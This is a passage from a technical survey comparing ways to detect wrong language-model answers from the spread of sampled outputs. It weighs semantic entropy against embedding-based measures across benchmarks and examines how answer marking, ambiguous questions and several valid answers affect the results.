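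The prompts differed in a way that could matter more. Grewal and colleagues asked for answers of a few words, whereas Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked for full sentences. Two sentences that repeat the question and differ only in a name share most of their words, so an encoder may place them close together even if they contradict each other. An entailment model is more likely to detect the contradiction. This explanation is only a conjecture. The studies also differed in the number of samples, the age of the models and the threshold for counting an answer as correct. Separating these causes would require rerunning one study and changing one setting at a time.

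### Is the problem entailment or the clusters?

Nguyen and colleagues compared more measures than the other three studies. They sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to questions from GPQA (graduate-level science), SciQ (school science), a set of arithmetic problems and SVAMP (short mathematical word problems). One of their baselines, the degree measure, is especially useful here. It is essentially 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers, as $V$ is, but the similarities come from an entailment model. These are the AUROCs averaged over the four language models:

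| Questions | Semantic entropy | Degree measure | $V$ | RDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.506 | 0.612 | 0.637 | 0.648 |
| SciQ | 0.612 | 0.726 | 0.744 | 0.756 |
| Arithmetic | 0.848 | 0.875 | 0.844 | 0.868 |
| SVAMP | 0.823 | 0.852 | 0.879 | 0.884 |
| All | 0.697 | 0.766 | 0.776 | 0.789 |

Embedding spread scores about 0.08 higher than semantic entropy overall, but averaging graded entailment scores instead of clustering gains 0.07 of that without embeddings. Embeddings add only 0.01 more. These results are therefore much stronger evidence against hard clusters than for embeddings.

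The lead also varies by subject. $V$ beats semantic entropy by 0.13 on both sets of science questions but only matches it on arithmetic. On GPQA, semantic entropy did no better than guessing. Clustering suits arithmetic because it is easy to tell whether two answers are equal, which is harder with free-text answers to graduate-level questions.

RDS improves on $V$ by another 0.013, and weighting it by probability raises the average to 0.797. These gains are small enough that the ranking of the measures can depend on the number of samples. With five answers from Falcon3 on GPQA, RDS had an AUROC of 0.602, slightly below $V$ (0.604) and well below the degree measure (0.638). With ten answers, RDS was ahead of both.

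When Nguyen and colleagues used each answer's distance from the mean to pick the best of ten, the chosen answers were right 62.8% of the time, compared with 61.5% for majority voting. Essentially all of this gain came from GPQA, and the two methods were level on the other three sets.

### Who decides which answers are wrong?

An AUROC is only as good as the verdicts behind it, and all four studies relied at least partly on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer $s$ and the reference output $t$, and compares the length of that sequence with the lengths of the two texts:

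$$\text{ROUGE-L}(s,t) = \frac{2 \times \text{length of the longest common sequence}}{\text{length}(s) + \text{length}(t)}$$

An answer counts as correct if its score passes a threshold. Three of the four studies used 0.3, though Nguyen and colleagues switched to exact matching for mathematics. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used 0.1 for their text questions. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses 0.5.

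These thresholds amount to very different limits on length. Suppose the reference output has two words and an answer of $n$ words contains both. Its score is $4/(n+2)$, so a perfectly correct answer passes only if it is short enough:

| Pass mark | Longest correct answer that passes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37 words |
| 0.3 | 11 words |
| 0.5 | 6 words |

Wrong answers can also score high enough to count as correct. If the reference output is "Queen Elizabeth II", the answer "Queen Elizabeth I" scores 0.67. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that an answer also scores highly if it differs from the reference only by a "not". They call the choice of threshold in the literature arbitrary and say it makes results from different papers impossible to compare.

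According to Gruber and Buettner, the original work on semantic entropy reported that the 0.3 threshold agreed with human judgement for 89% of answers on CoQA and 96% on TriviaQA. That supports using the threshold in that setting, but correct answers from wordier models can fail the same test.

#### Changing the marking can reverse the ranking

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) marks the same answers in two ways, by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and by a language model, GPT-4o mini. The study sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Its closest relative to embedding spread is EigenScore, which measures the spread of the language model's internal states. The average AUROCs were:

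| Model | Marking | Semantic entropy | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ROUGE-L | 0.751 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | 0.760 | 0.686 |
| Mistral 7B | ROUGE-L | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Mistral 7B | Language model | 0.712 | 0.656 |

EigenScore predicts wrong answers better than clustering for both models when answers are marked by word overlap, but worse for both models on all three datasets when a language model does the marking. The averages also reverse when the prompt contains five example answers, though EigenScore's deficit under the language model's marking then shrinks from 0.07 to 0.03 for Llama and from 0.06 to 0.04 for Mistral.

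Answer length is the likely reason. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold whether or not they were right, so a score that flags long answers will look accurate under that marking. EigenScore rises steeply with answer length, with a correlation of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, while the correlations for semantic entropy are 0.44 and 0.63. Length predicts wrong answers fairly well even under the better marking. With example answers in the prompt, the average length of the ten samples had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy.

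The paper's headline figure, a fall in AUROC of up to 45.9%, overstates the effect. It refers to perplexity, a score based on token probabilities, whose AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on NQ-Open. The paper divides the fall by the lower number, but the usual method is to divide by the starting value, which gives a fall of 31%.

Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with only 40% of the "wrong" marks given by ROUGE-L, compared with 74% of those given by the language model. Both figures are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two markers disagreed. Vashurin and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human judges agreed on 98% of single factual claims in English and 89% in Arabic, Russian and Chinese.

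These findings weaken the case for the spread but do not overturn it. EigenScore uses internal states and a log-determinant, so its dependence on length need not extend to SEU. With some encoders, longer texts have more similar embeddings, so the spread would fall with length and marking by ROUGE-L would put it at a disadvantage. Grewal and colleagues also asked for brief answers, which makes the problem smaller. It is still suspicious that, in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the spread had its largest leads on the two datasets marked by ROUGE-L. But clustering should also be hardest on those datasets, so either the marking or the difficulty of clustering could explain the leads.

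*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings to mark answers, counting an answer as correct if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a reference output exceeds 0.85. An encoder that barely separates "1918" from "1919" would then miss the same errors in both the uncertainty score and the marking.

### What broader benchmarks find

Benchmarks by researchers with no stake in either method would be the best referees, but the two largest leave out the spread of embeddings from an external encoder. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compare 16 methods on 17 datasets, with five sampled answers per question at temperature 1 and GPT-4o mini as the marker. The nearest substitute for embedding spread is a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares the main answer with each sample through embeddings of their individual words. Another version uses an entailment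 model. Averaged over two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROCs were:

| Method | Question answering | Mathematics | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| EigenScore | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Average word overlap | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT, word embeddings | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

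Semantic entropy ranks at or near the bottom of each column. The two SelfCheckGPT methods perform about equally on question answering. This fits the results of Nguyen and colleagues, in which the choice between embeddings and entailment makes little difference once a method compares answers by degree. Entailment does slightly better on summaries.

None of the methods in the table did as well as perplexity, which needs only one answer and averaged 0.70 on question answering. SAPLMA, a classifier that uses the model's internal states, reached 0.78, but it had the advantage of being trained on examples labelled right or wrong.

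Even the low AUROCs may overstate how well the weaker methods work. None in the benchmark's main table is below 0.5, although about fifty are within three points above it. A useless score's AUROC should fall below 0.5 about half the time by chance. The most likely explanation is that Li, Fang and colleagues reversed any score that ranked right answers as more uncertain than wrong ones. The method would then get credit for a ranking that users couldn't exploit, because without labelled answers they wouldn't know to reverse it.

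#### How weak a single signal can be

Bera and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on seven question-answering datasets. Semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595, and a group of five measures of embedding spread had 0.575. Neither is much better than guessing, and the difference between them is too small to show which predicts wrong answers better.

A classifier trained on 31 signals, including both of these, reached 0.81. Bera and colleagues conclude that a combination is essential. But within single datasets, the combined score managed only 0.54 to 0.75, with an average of 0.63. The pooled figure is higher because the share of wrong answers runs from 27% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, to 85% on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps. A classifier can therefore do well just by recognising the kind of question. With the dataset sizes listed in the paper, a score that knew only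 which dataset a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.78. (The listed sizes add up to 6,017 questions, while the paper gives a total of 7,617.)

Bera and colleagues rescaled every signal separately within each dataset, which should make the datasets harder to tell apart, but the gap between 0.63 and 0.81 suggests that the classifier could still distinguish them. The results within datasets are the relevant ones for someone who wants to find the wrong answers to one kind of question, and there the gain from 31 signals is much smaller than the headline result suggests.

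### Long answers

Vashurin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that clusters become less useful as answers grow. They ran two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, on seven datasets of questions, translations and summaries, and grouped the outputs by length. They avoided a pass mark by using the prediction-rejection ratio, and measured quality with AlignScore, a trained model that compares an output with its reference. Some of their results:

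| Method | 1–2 characters | 25–85 | 139–210 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole output | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Number of clusters | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Average word overlap | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Degree measure, entailment | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The output's probability is the best of these predictors for outputs of one or two characters, such as a multiple-choice letter, so sampling is not worth the effort there. For the longest outputs, probability is among the worst predictors, counting clusters barely works, and semantic entropy does much worse than the two methods that average a graded similarity over all pairs. Average word overlap is SEU with ROUGE-L in place of the cosine, so its results support SEU's averaging step but don't show how much an encoder would add.

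These figures don't separate the effect of output length from that of task type. The shortest outputs are mostly multiple-choice answers, and the longest include worked solutions to mathematics problems, translations and summaries. As in *BEACON*, a method can score better on pooled data by separating easy tasks from hard ones. The longest band ends at 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words, so the figures don't cover reports of several pages.

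The mathematics results in *OpenHalDet* also suggest that clustering needs short, self-contained answers. The models there wrote out their reasoning, and semantic entropy fell to 0.56 while average word overlap reached 0.74. Semantic entropy reached 0.85 on the arithmetic problems used by Nguyen and colleagues, though the two studies differ in more than answer length.

A more basic weakness of any method that gives a very long text a single score is that the score can't show which claim is wrong. A biography may contain nineteen correct claims and one false one, and the user needs to know which to check. Vashurin and colleagues therefore split generated biographies of up to 256 tokens into separate claims. They left sampling methods out of this test because sampled texts may diverge too much and omit some of the claims. The best of the remaining methods, which checks whether the model's alternative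 word choices would have changed a claim's meaning, had an AUROC of 0.74 on English biographies by Mistral 7B.

### Evidence from newer models

Nearly all of these results come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and several of those models are years old. The black-box test by Vashurin and colleagues is a partial exception because it included GPT-4o mini. In that test, methods that compare samples clearly beat the model's stated confidence on CoQA and TriviaQA but lost to it on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

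*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, from October 2026, uses newer models: Google's lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the open MiniCPM-o 4.5. Each gave six answers to questions about sound, pictures or both. The study compares the Euclidean form of RDS with the share of answers in the largest cluster of equal meaning. That share differs from semantic entropy, but both depend only on how the answers divide into clusters. A language model did the clustering, and the AUROCs were:

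| Questions about | Gemini: RDS | Gemini: largest cluster | MiniCPM: RDS | MiniCPM: largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Pictures | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Both, multiple choice | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Both, open answer | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Clustering predicts wrong answers better than RDS in seven of the eight comparisons. RDS has the better average for Gemini only because of the questions about sound, where Gemini's sampled answers agreed with each other slightly more often when it was wrong. Without those questions, clustering averages 0.64 and RDS 0.58. On questions about both sound and pictures, RDS predicts MiniCPM's wrong answers no better than guessing.

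One reason may be that these final answers are short and separate from the reasoning, so a good language model can easily identify which ones match. The distance between two different answers then adds little information. A model whose samples are split between "violin" and "viola" is no more likely to be right than one whose samples are split between "violin" and "drum", even though the embeddings of "violin" and "viola" are closer together.

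Spread can still add information that clustering doesn't capture. The study also compared questions only with others on which the largest cluster had the same share of the answers, so cluster size couldn't help predict which answers were wrong. In this comparison, RDS had an AUROC of 0.75 for Gemini on sound, 0.64 for MiniCPM on sound and 0.57 for MiniCPM on pictures. In the other five cases, its results were indistinguishable from chance.

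## What does the spread show when several answers are correct?

Most questions in these comparisons had one right answer, or at least only one in the answer key. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that uncertainty scores work well on such questions and fail on others. They tested clusters of answers with the same meaning, but the core of their argument also applies to embedding spread.

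Let $p_i$ be the share of a model's outputs that fall into cluster $i$, and $p^*_i$ the share that an ideal model would produce. Tomov and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_i p^*_i \log\frac{p^*_i}{p_i}$$

This is the model's error. It is zero only if the model's shares match the ideal ones. Aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of $p^*$, which is zero if only one answer is right.

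### With one right answer, entropy tracks error

If only one answer is right, $p^*$ gives it all the weight, and the error is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for that answer. High entropy then guarantees some error. With two possible answers, an entropy of at least 0.50 nats means that neither has a probability above 0.8, so the error is at least $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22. The guarantee is weaker when there are more possible answers. With 30, the right answer can have a probability of 0.93 even when the entropy is 0.50, and the error is then only 0.07.

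A model can have low entropy and still be wrong, but a well-trained model cannot be wrong in this way often. If the entropy is at most 0.50, one answer has a probability of at least 0.8. If that answer is wrong, the error is at least $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61. Suppose the average error over all questions is 0.2 and half of the questions have low entropy. Then at most 12% of all questions, or 25% of the low-entropy ones, can have an error of 1.61 or more. The model's most probable answer is therefore right on at least 75% of the low-entropy questions.

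### With several, the same outputs can be perfect or badly wrong

When several answers may be correct, the true distribution $p^*$ can be any distribution, including the model's own. Tomov and colleagues prove that for every output distribution $p$, the error is zero under one possible $p^*$ and at least $\log K$ under another, where $K$ is the number of possible answers. The error is zero when $p^*$ equals $p$. It is at least $\log K$ when $p^*$ puts all its weight on the model's least probable answer, because that answer's probability under $p$ is at most $1/K$.

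With two possible answers, A and B, the extremes are:

| Model's answers | Entropy | Error if the ideal shares are the same | Error if only B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.33 | 0 | 2.30 |

Any score computed from the outputs alone has the same value in both of the last two columns, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two cases. This includes the measures of embedding spread, because with a fixed encoder, SEU, $V$ and the log-determinants depend only on which outputs the model gives and how often. For example, if the embeddings of A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.5, an even split between them gives a $V$ of 0.25 whether both answers are correct or only one is.

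Measuring the distance between the outputs and reference outputs also doesn't show whether the spread comes from several correct answers or from errors. For this even split, the expected squared distance is 0.5 both when the two answers are equally acceptable, so the model is never wrong, and when only A is right, so it is wrong half the time. The distances match because the variance of the acceptable answers in the first case equals the squared bias in the second.

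The proof rules out a guarantee that spread tracks a model's uncertainty, but the two may still be usefully correlated. If most questions put to a model have one right answer, a wide spread will usually mean the model is unsure of the answer. How much reliability the measure loses in practice depends on the questions and the model.

Disagreement between the members of an ensemble has the same limitation. Suppose each member always gives its own answer, different from all the others, and all the answers are equally acceptable. The members then disagree as much as possible, even though their pooled distribution is exactly right.

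### An experiment with Wikipedia counts

To measure the loss, Tomov and colleagues needed $p^*$ for real questions. They took two existing sets of questions with several answers, MAQA and AmbigQA, and reworded each question to ask for one answer. For each answer, they counted the Wikipedia passages that mention it along with the question's subject, using an entailment model to check that each passage states the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives shares of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The final sets contain 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

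They tested the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, with 30 sampled outputs per question. The ranking score in the table is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty also has the larger error. As with AUROC, 0.5 is guessing. The ranges cover the six models, except that the three base models form one ensemble and the three instruction-trained models another:

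| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Small network reading internal states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Iterative prompting is the only one of the four methods designed for questions with several correct answers. It adds a possible answer to the prompt and measures how closely the model's next answer follows it, on the assumption that the added answer will not influence a model that has learned the subject. It did no better than semantic entropy.

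Scores of 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA are weak but better than chance. With 2,553 questions, an uninformative score would fall within about 0.013 of 0.5 in 95% of cases. For AmbigQA, then, Tomov and colleagues go too far in concluding that no method significantly beats a random baseline. They attribute the better results on AmbigQA to its many questions for which one answer has nearly all the weight.

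As Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's ranking score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but unexpectedly fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Small models often haven't learned any of the right answers and respond at random, so their high entropy does accompany high error. The proof applies equally to these small models, so it leaves room for a useful correlation between entropy and error.

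#### Are Wikipedia counts the truth?

Wikipedia mention counts are a questionable standard for how often a model should state a fact. By this standard, a model asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen* should say "Elsa" 67% of the time and "Anna" 33%, because the counts are 188 and 91. Both answers are right, and a user has no reason to want that ratio. Tomov and colleagues defend the counts as a stand-in for the answer frequencies in the training data, which an ideal model would reproduce. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach those frequencies as their training data grow.

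The choice of text collection makes little difference. For Gemma 3 12B, semantic entropy scored between 0.53 and 0.55 on MAQA and between 0.60 and 0.66 on AmbigQA, whether the counts came from Wikipedia or one of two large training collections. When Tomov and colleagues allowed for chance variation in the counts, the scores fell further, to as low as 0.50 on MAQA and 0.56 on AmbigQA. They regard this as support for their findings, but it could equally mean that inaccurate counts explain part of the original drop, since random errors in the target pull any ranking's score towards 0.5.

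A more serious problem is what the error measures. Let $s$ be the share of the model's outputs that are right, and $q$ the distribution of its right outputs alone. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = -\log s + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q)$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises giving the right answers in the wrong proportions. The study assigns a probability of 0.01 to answers missing from the sample, so a model that always answers "heat" to the fire-triangle question has a second term of about 1.9, even though it is never wrong. A model that is wrong half the time but gives the right answers in the ideal proportions has an error of only 0.69.

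Someone who needs one right answer cares only about the first term. The instruction-trained models had an entropy of zero on most questions, so their "errors" may often have been harmless. The impossibility proof still holds, because one cannot determine $s$ from the outputs alone either. But the experiment probably makes the scores look worse at detecting wrong answers than they are.

### When any right answer counts

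*Why Don't You Know?* is a better test of that, because it accepts any valid answer as right. Of its methods, the degree measure is the closest to embedding spread. The average drop over its 539 matched pairs of questions hides a sharp difference between models:

| Model | Semantic entropy, one valid answer | Several | Degree measure, one valid answer | Several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
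| Gemma 3 12B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The figures are AUROCs. They fall little or not at all for the three smaller models, and by 0.11 to 0.24 for the two strongest. The study's explanation is that a small model may have learned only one valid answer and repeat it, while a large one has learned several and alternates between them. The large model's spread is then higher even when its answers are correct, so it is wrongly measured as uncertain. GPT-4.1's figures are imprecise because it gave only 28 wrong answers to the questions with one valid answer and 44 to those with several.

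Two newer reasoning models show the same pattern. When several answers were valid, the prediction-rejection ratio of the degree measure fell from 0.69 to 0.27 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.62 to 0.18 for GPT-5.6. Counting clusters gave a ratio of -0.03 for GPT-5.6, slightly worse than discarding answers at random. So the problem is likely to grow as models improve.

Even standard benchmarks contain ambiguous questions. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) used labels from a language model to estimate that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous. Uncertainty scores predicted errors better on the unambiguous questions. Training separate error predictors for the two kinds of question, or penalising ambiguous ones, raised the prediction-rejection ratio by more than 0.10 for some measures. Both methods need a separate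 source of information about which questions are ambiguous, because semantic entropy detected them at best slightly better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Clarifying the question first

The main reply to the impossibility argument is to use information beyond the outputs. Some questions have several right answers because they are unclear. "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could be about teams or players. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a language model write several clarified versions of a question and then collect answers to each. The entropy of all the answers together splits into two parts:

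$$H(\text{all answers}) = \underbrace{\text{average } H(\text{answers to one version})}_{\text{within}} + \text{between}$$

This resembles the law of total variance, with clarified questions in place of models, but the labels are swapped. In an ensemble, disagreement between models counts as epistemic uncertainty. Here the disagreement is between readings of the question, so Hou and colleagues call it aleatoric. They treat the uncertainty that remains once the question is clear as epistemic, and acknowledge that this departs from the traditional definition.

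For the baseball question, two models with the same overall spread now look different:

| Model's answers | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Yankees" for teams, "Yogi Berra" for players | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Each answer half the time for either version | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The first model knows both answers and only needs to be told which question the user meant. The second is confused.

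#### Spectral Uncertainty

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to embeddings. Its method, Spectral Uncertainty, replaces the entropy of clusters with von Neumann entropy, so a question counts as less ambiguous when its readings have answers close in meaning than when their answers are unrelated. GPT-4o wrote up to ten clarifications per question, and the model under test answered each one ten times at temperature 0.5.

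The first test was whether the between part can tell ambiguous inputs from clear ones. It used 200 questions from AmbigQA and a synthetic set of instructions called AmbigInst:

| Measure | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Kernel entropy | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Clarification with clusters | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
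| Spectral Uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

On AmbigQA, the spread of answers to the original question is almost no help in detecting ambiguity. This may be because the models pick one reading and stick to it. In *Why Don't You Know?*, for example, GPT-4.1 did not ask for clarification on any of 539 deliberately vague questions. The spread is more informative once the question is clarified. It is less certain that embeddings then improve on clusters, because an AUROC from 200 questions has a margin of error of about 0.08. Embeddings have a much larger lead on AmbigInst.

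The second test used the total to predict wrong answers. On TriviaQA, Spectral Uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.92 for Phi-4 and 0.85 for Llama 4, compared with 0.86 and 0.74 for kernel entropy. On Natural Questions, it was level with the best alternative for Llama 4 and slightly behind Kernel Language Entropy for Phi-4. But it needed help from a strong model and used up to 100 answers per question, while kernel entropy used ten. Most of the gain on TriviaQA remained when clusters replaced embeddings (0.89 and 0.83). Much as with the paraphrases that Cox and colleagues tested, the benefit seems to come mainly from varying the question.

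Walha and colleagues report no test of the within part alone. This is a significant omission because that part should reveal gaps in the model's knowledge.

#### Ignorance leaks into the ambiguity score

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, object that answers are a poor way to detect ambiguity because they also depend on the model's knowledge. A model with no knowledge of either reading of a question may guess the same answer for both, which hides the ambiguity. It may also guess different answers for two clarifications that mean the same thing, which falsely suggests ambiguity.

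Small samples make the second problem worse. Suppose a question is clear, but the clarifying model generates ten equivalent versions of it, and the model under test is sampled ten times on each version and produces a new, unrelated answer every time. The answers to each version have an entropy of $\log 10$, while all 100 answers together have an entropy of $\log 100$. The between part is the difference, 2.30 nats, which is more than three times the score of the baseball question, although all the uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance.

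Nahum and colleagues found signs of such leakage. When they kept the clarifications fixed but switched to a smaller answering model, the AUROC for ambiguity on AmbigQA fell by up to 0.04. The two parts of the score were also correlated, at up to about 0.5 for Spectral Uncertainty. The correlation alone is weak evidence because obscure questions could well be both ambiguous and hard.

The alternative method skips the answers and clusters the clarifications by meaning, optionally estimates how likely each reading is, and takes the entropy. Its AUROC averaged 0.63 over three datasets, against 0.61 for the better of the two answer-based methods, and it used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Spectral Uncertainty lost its advantage in this comparison, doing worse on AmbigQA than clarification with clusters for all three models tested. The alternative method identifies unclear questions but doesn't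 estimate whether the model knows the answer.

#### What clarification cannot remove

Neither approach helps with a clear question that has several right answers, such as "Name one component of the fire triangle." If a model outputs "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" equally often, the within part is 1.10 and the between part is zero, so the method attributes the whole spread to ignorance even though all three answers are correct. Nahum and colleagues place such questions outside their scope, and Tomov and colleagues make the same criticism of Hou's method. For these questions, the impossibility proof applies in full to the within part.

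A system could instead check whether each distinct output is acceptable, using a source or another model. This adds the information missing from the spread, but the judgement then depends on the check rather than the spread.

### When a wide spread is the goal

When a user asks for brainstorming, they want many different outputs, so a narrow spread is a fault. *Generation space size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) treats too wide and too narrow a spread as one problem, in which the model's range of outputs doesn't match the range the prompt allows. Nobody can count all the acceptable emails, but "Write an email" clearly allows more than "Write an email to Dan".

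They built 9,300 pairs of prompts with a known order of this kind. Some add requirements to a request, some join several requests with "or", and some ask the model to choose from a shorter or longer list. A measure is right about a pair if it gives the broader prompt the higher score. Ten outputs per prompt at temperature 1 gave these shares of correct pairs:

| Model | Log-determinant of embeddings | Word overlap | Semantic entropy |
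|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The first measure, EigenScore computed with an external encoder, beats semantic entropy by 0.09 to 0.17 for every model. Clustering probably fails here as it does on other long outputs, because ten emails form about ten clusters under either prompt.

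Even so, 0.59 to 0.75 is modest when guessing gives 0.5. A measure can rank a pair wrongly because the measure is poor, or because the model really does produce a narrower range of outputs for the broader prompt. To compare measures, Yu and colleagues have to assume that the second cause is rare enough not to distort the comparison. Yet they also conclude that the range of a model's outputs is often a poor match for the range a prompt allows, and the smallest Qwen3 model did better than the largest on seven of the eight measures they tried.

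In a set of 1,740 prompts, the log-determinant was also higher on average for ambiguous prompts than for clear ones. This difference was statistically significant for all five models, while the difference in semantic entropy was significant for only two. But with this many prompts, even a small difference can be significant. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common and the scores were normally distributed, the strongest of these results would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.59.

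A measure of spread can also serve as a training target. Yu and colleagues scored each output by how much removing it from the set lowers the log-determinant, then trained a model to prefer good outputs with high scores. On creative prompts, measured lexical diversity rose from 0.18 to 0.32, while the quality score from a separate model stayed at 0.114. Raising the temperature to 3 gave slightly more diversity (0.35) but cut the quality score to 0.084. Training with a simpler distance between outputs worked about as well, with a diversity of 0.29 and a quality score of 0.119.

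### Image prompts that leave much open

Nearly every image prompt leaves something unspecified, such as the lighting, the background or the angle. A vague prompt should produce more varied images than a detailed one. In *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*, Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues (2024) compared 2,000 minimal prompts, each consisting of "An image of" and an object's name, with 20,000 detailed descriptions. They generated two images per prompt with each of four models and measured how different the two were.

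This difference barely separated vague prompts from detailed ones. The average AUROC was 0.59 with pixel differences and 0.51 with LPIPS, a measure designed to match human judgements of visual similarity. Franchi and colleagues explain that two images can differ greatly without any change in content. For example, swapping the black and white stripes on a zebra changes most of its pixels. Even detailed prompts allow many such changes. Embedding spread might still work for images, since the test used only two images per prompt and no encoder trained to represent content.

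PUNC has a vision-language model caption one generated image, then compares the caption with the prompt. Precision is the share of the caption that appears in the prompt, so low precision should mean that the image model had to fill in many details the prompt left out. When measured by matching words, precision separated vague from detailed prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because a 40-word caption can share at most four words with a four-word prompt, so its precision cannot exceed 10% whatever the image shows. Counting the words in the prompt would probably work just as well, without generating an image. When Franchi and colleagues instead added spelling mistakes to the detailed prompts and deleted half the words, the AUROC of the same score fell to 0.35, which is worse than guessing.

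Recall, the other half of PUNC, is more useful for deciding whether to trust an image. It is the share of the prompt that appears in the caption, so details the prompt left open don't affect it. Low recall identified prompts about microscope images with an average AUROC of 0.91 and prompts about satellite images with 0.89, two subjects that should be less familiar to the image models. For textures, the average was only 0.57. These tests measure how well recall detects unfamiliar subjects, not how well it detects images that people judge to be wrong.

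## When is the spread small although the output is bad?

For anyone who uses the spread as a filter, bad outputs with a small spread matter more than good outputs with a wide one, because the filter lets the bad outputs through. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) counted such cases in *When Models Hesitate*. They sampled five outputs per prompt at temperature 0.7 from two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models. The prompts were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a rule to follow, such as writing a sentence without digits. All five outputs agreed in 421 of 520 cases, and 40 of those answers (9.5%) were wrong. In the other 99 cases, 61 were wrong. Agreement is therefore evidence that an answer is right, but 40 of the 101 errors showed no spread.

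The share of errors that were unanimous is higher without the rule-following prompts. On those prompts, the five outputs counted as agreeing whenever they all passed a rule check or all failed it, so the agreement score already included part of the judgment of correctness. The score's AUROC there was 0.963, which is possible only if at most two of the 30 errors were unanimous. At least 38 of the 71 errors on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, more than half, must therefore have been unanimous.

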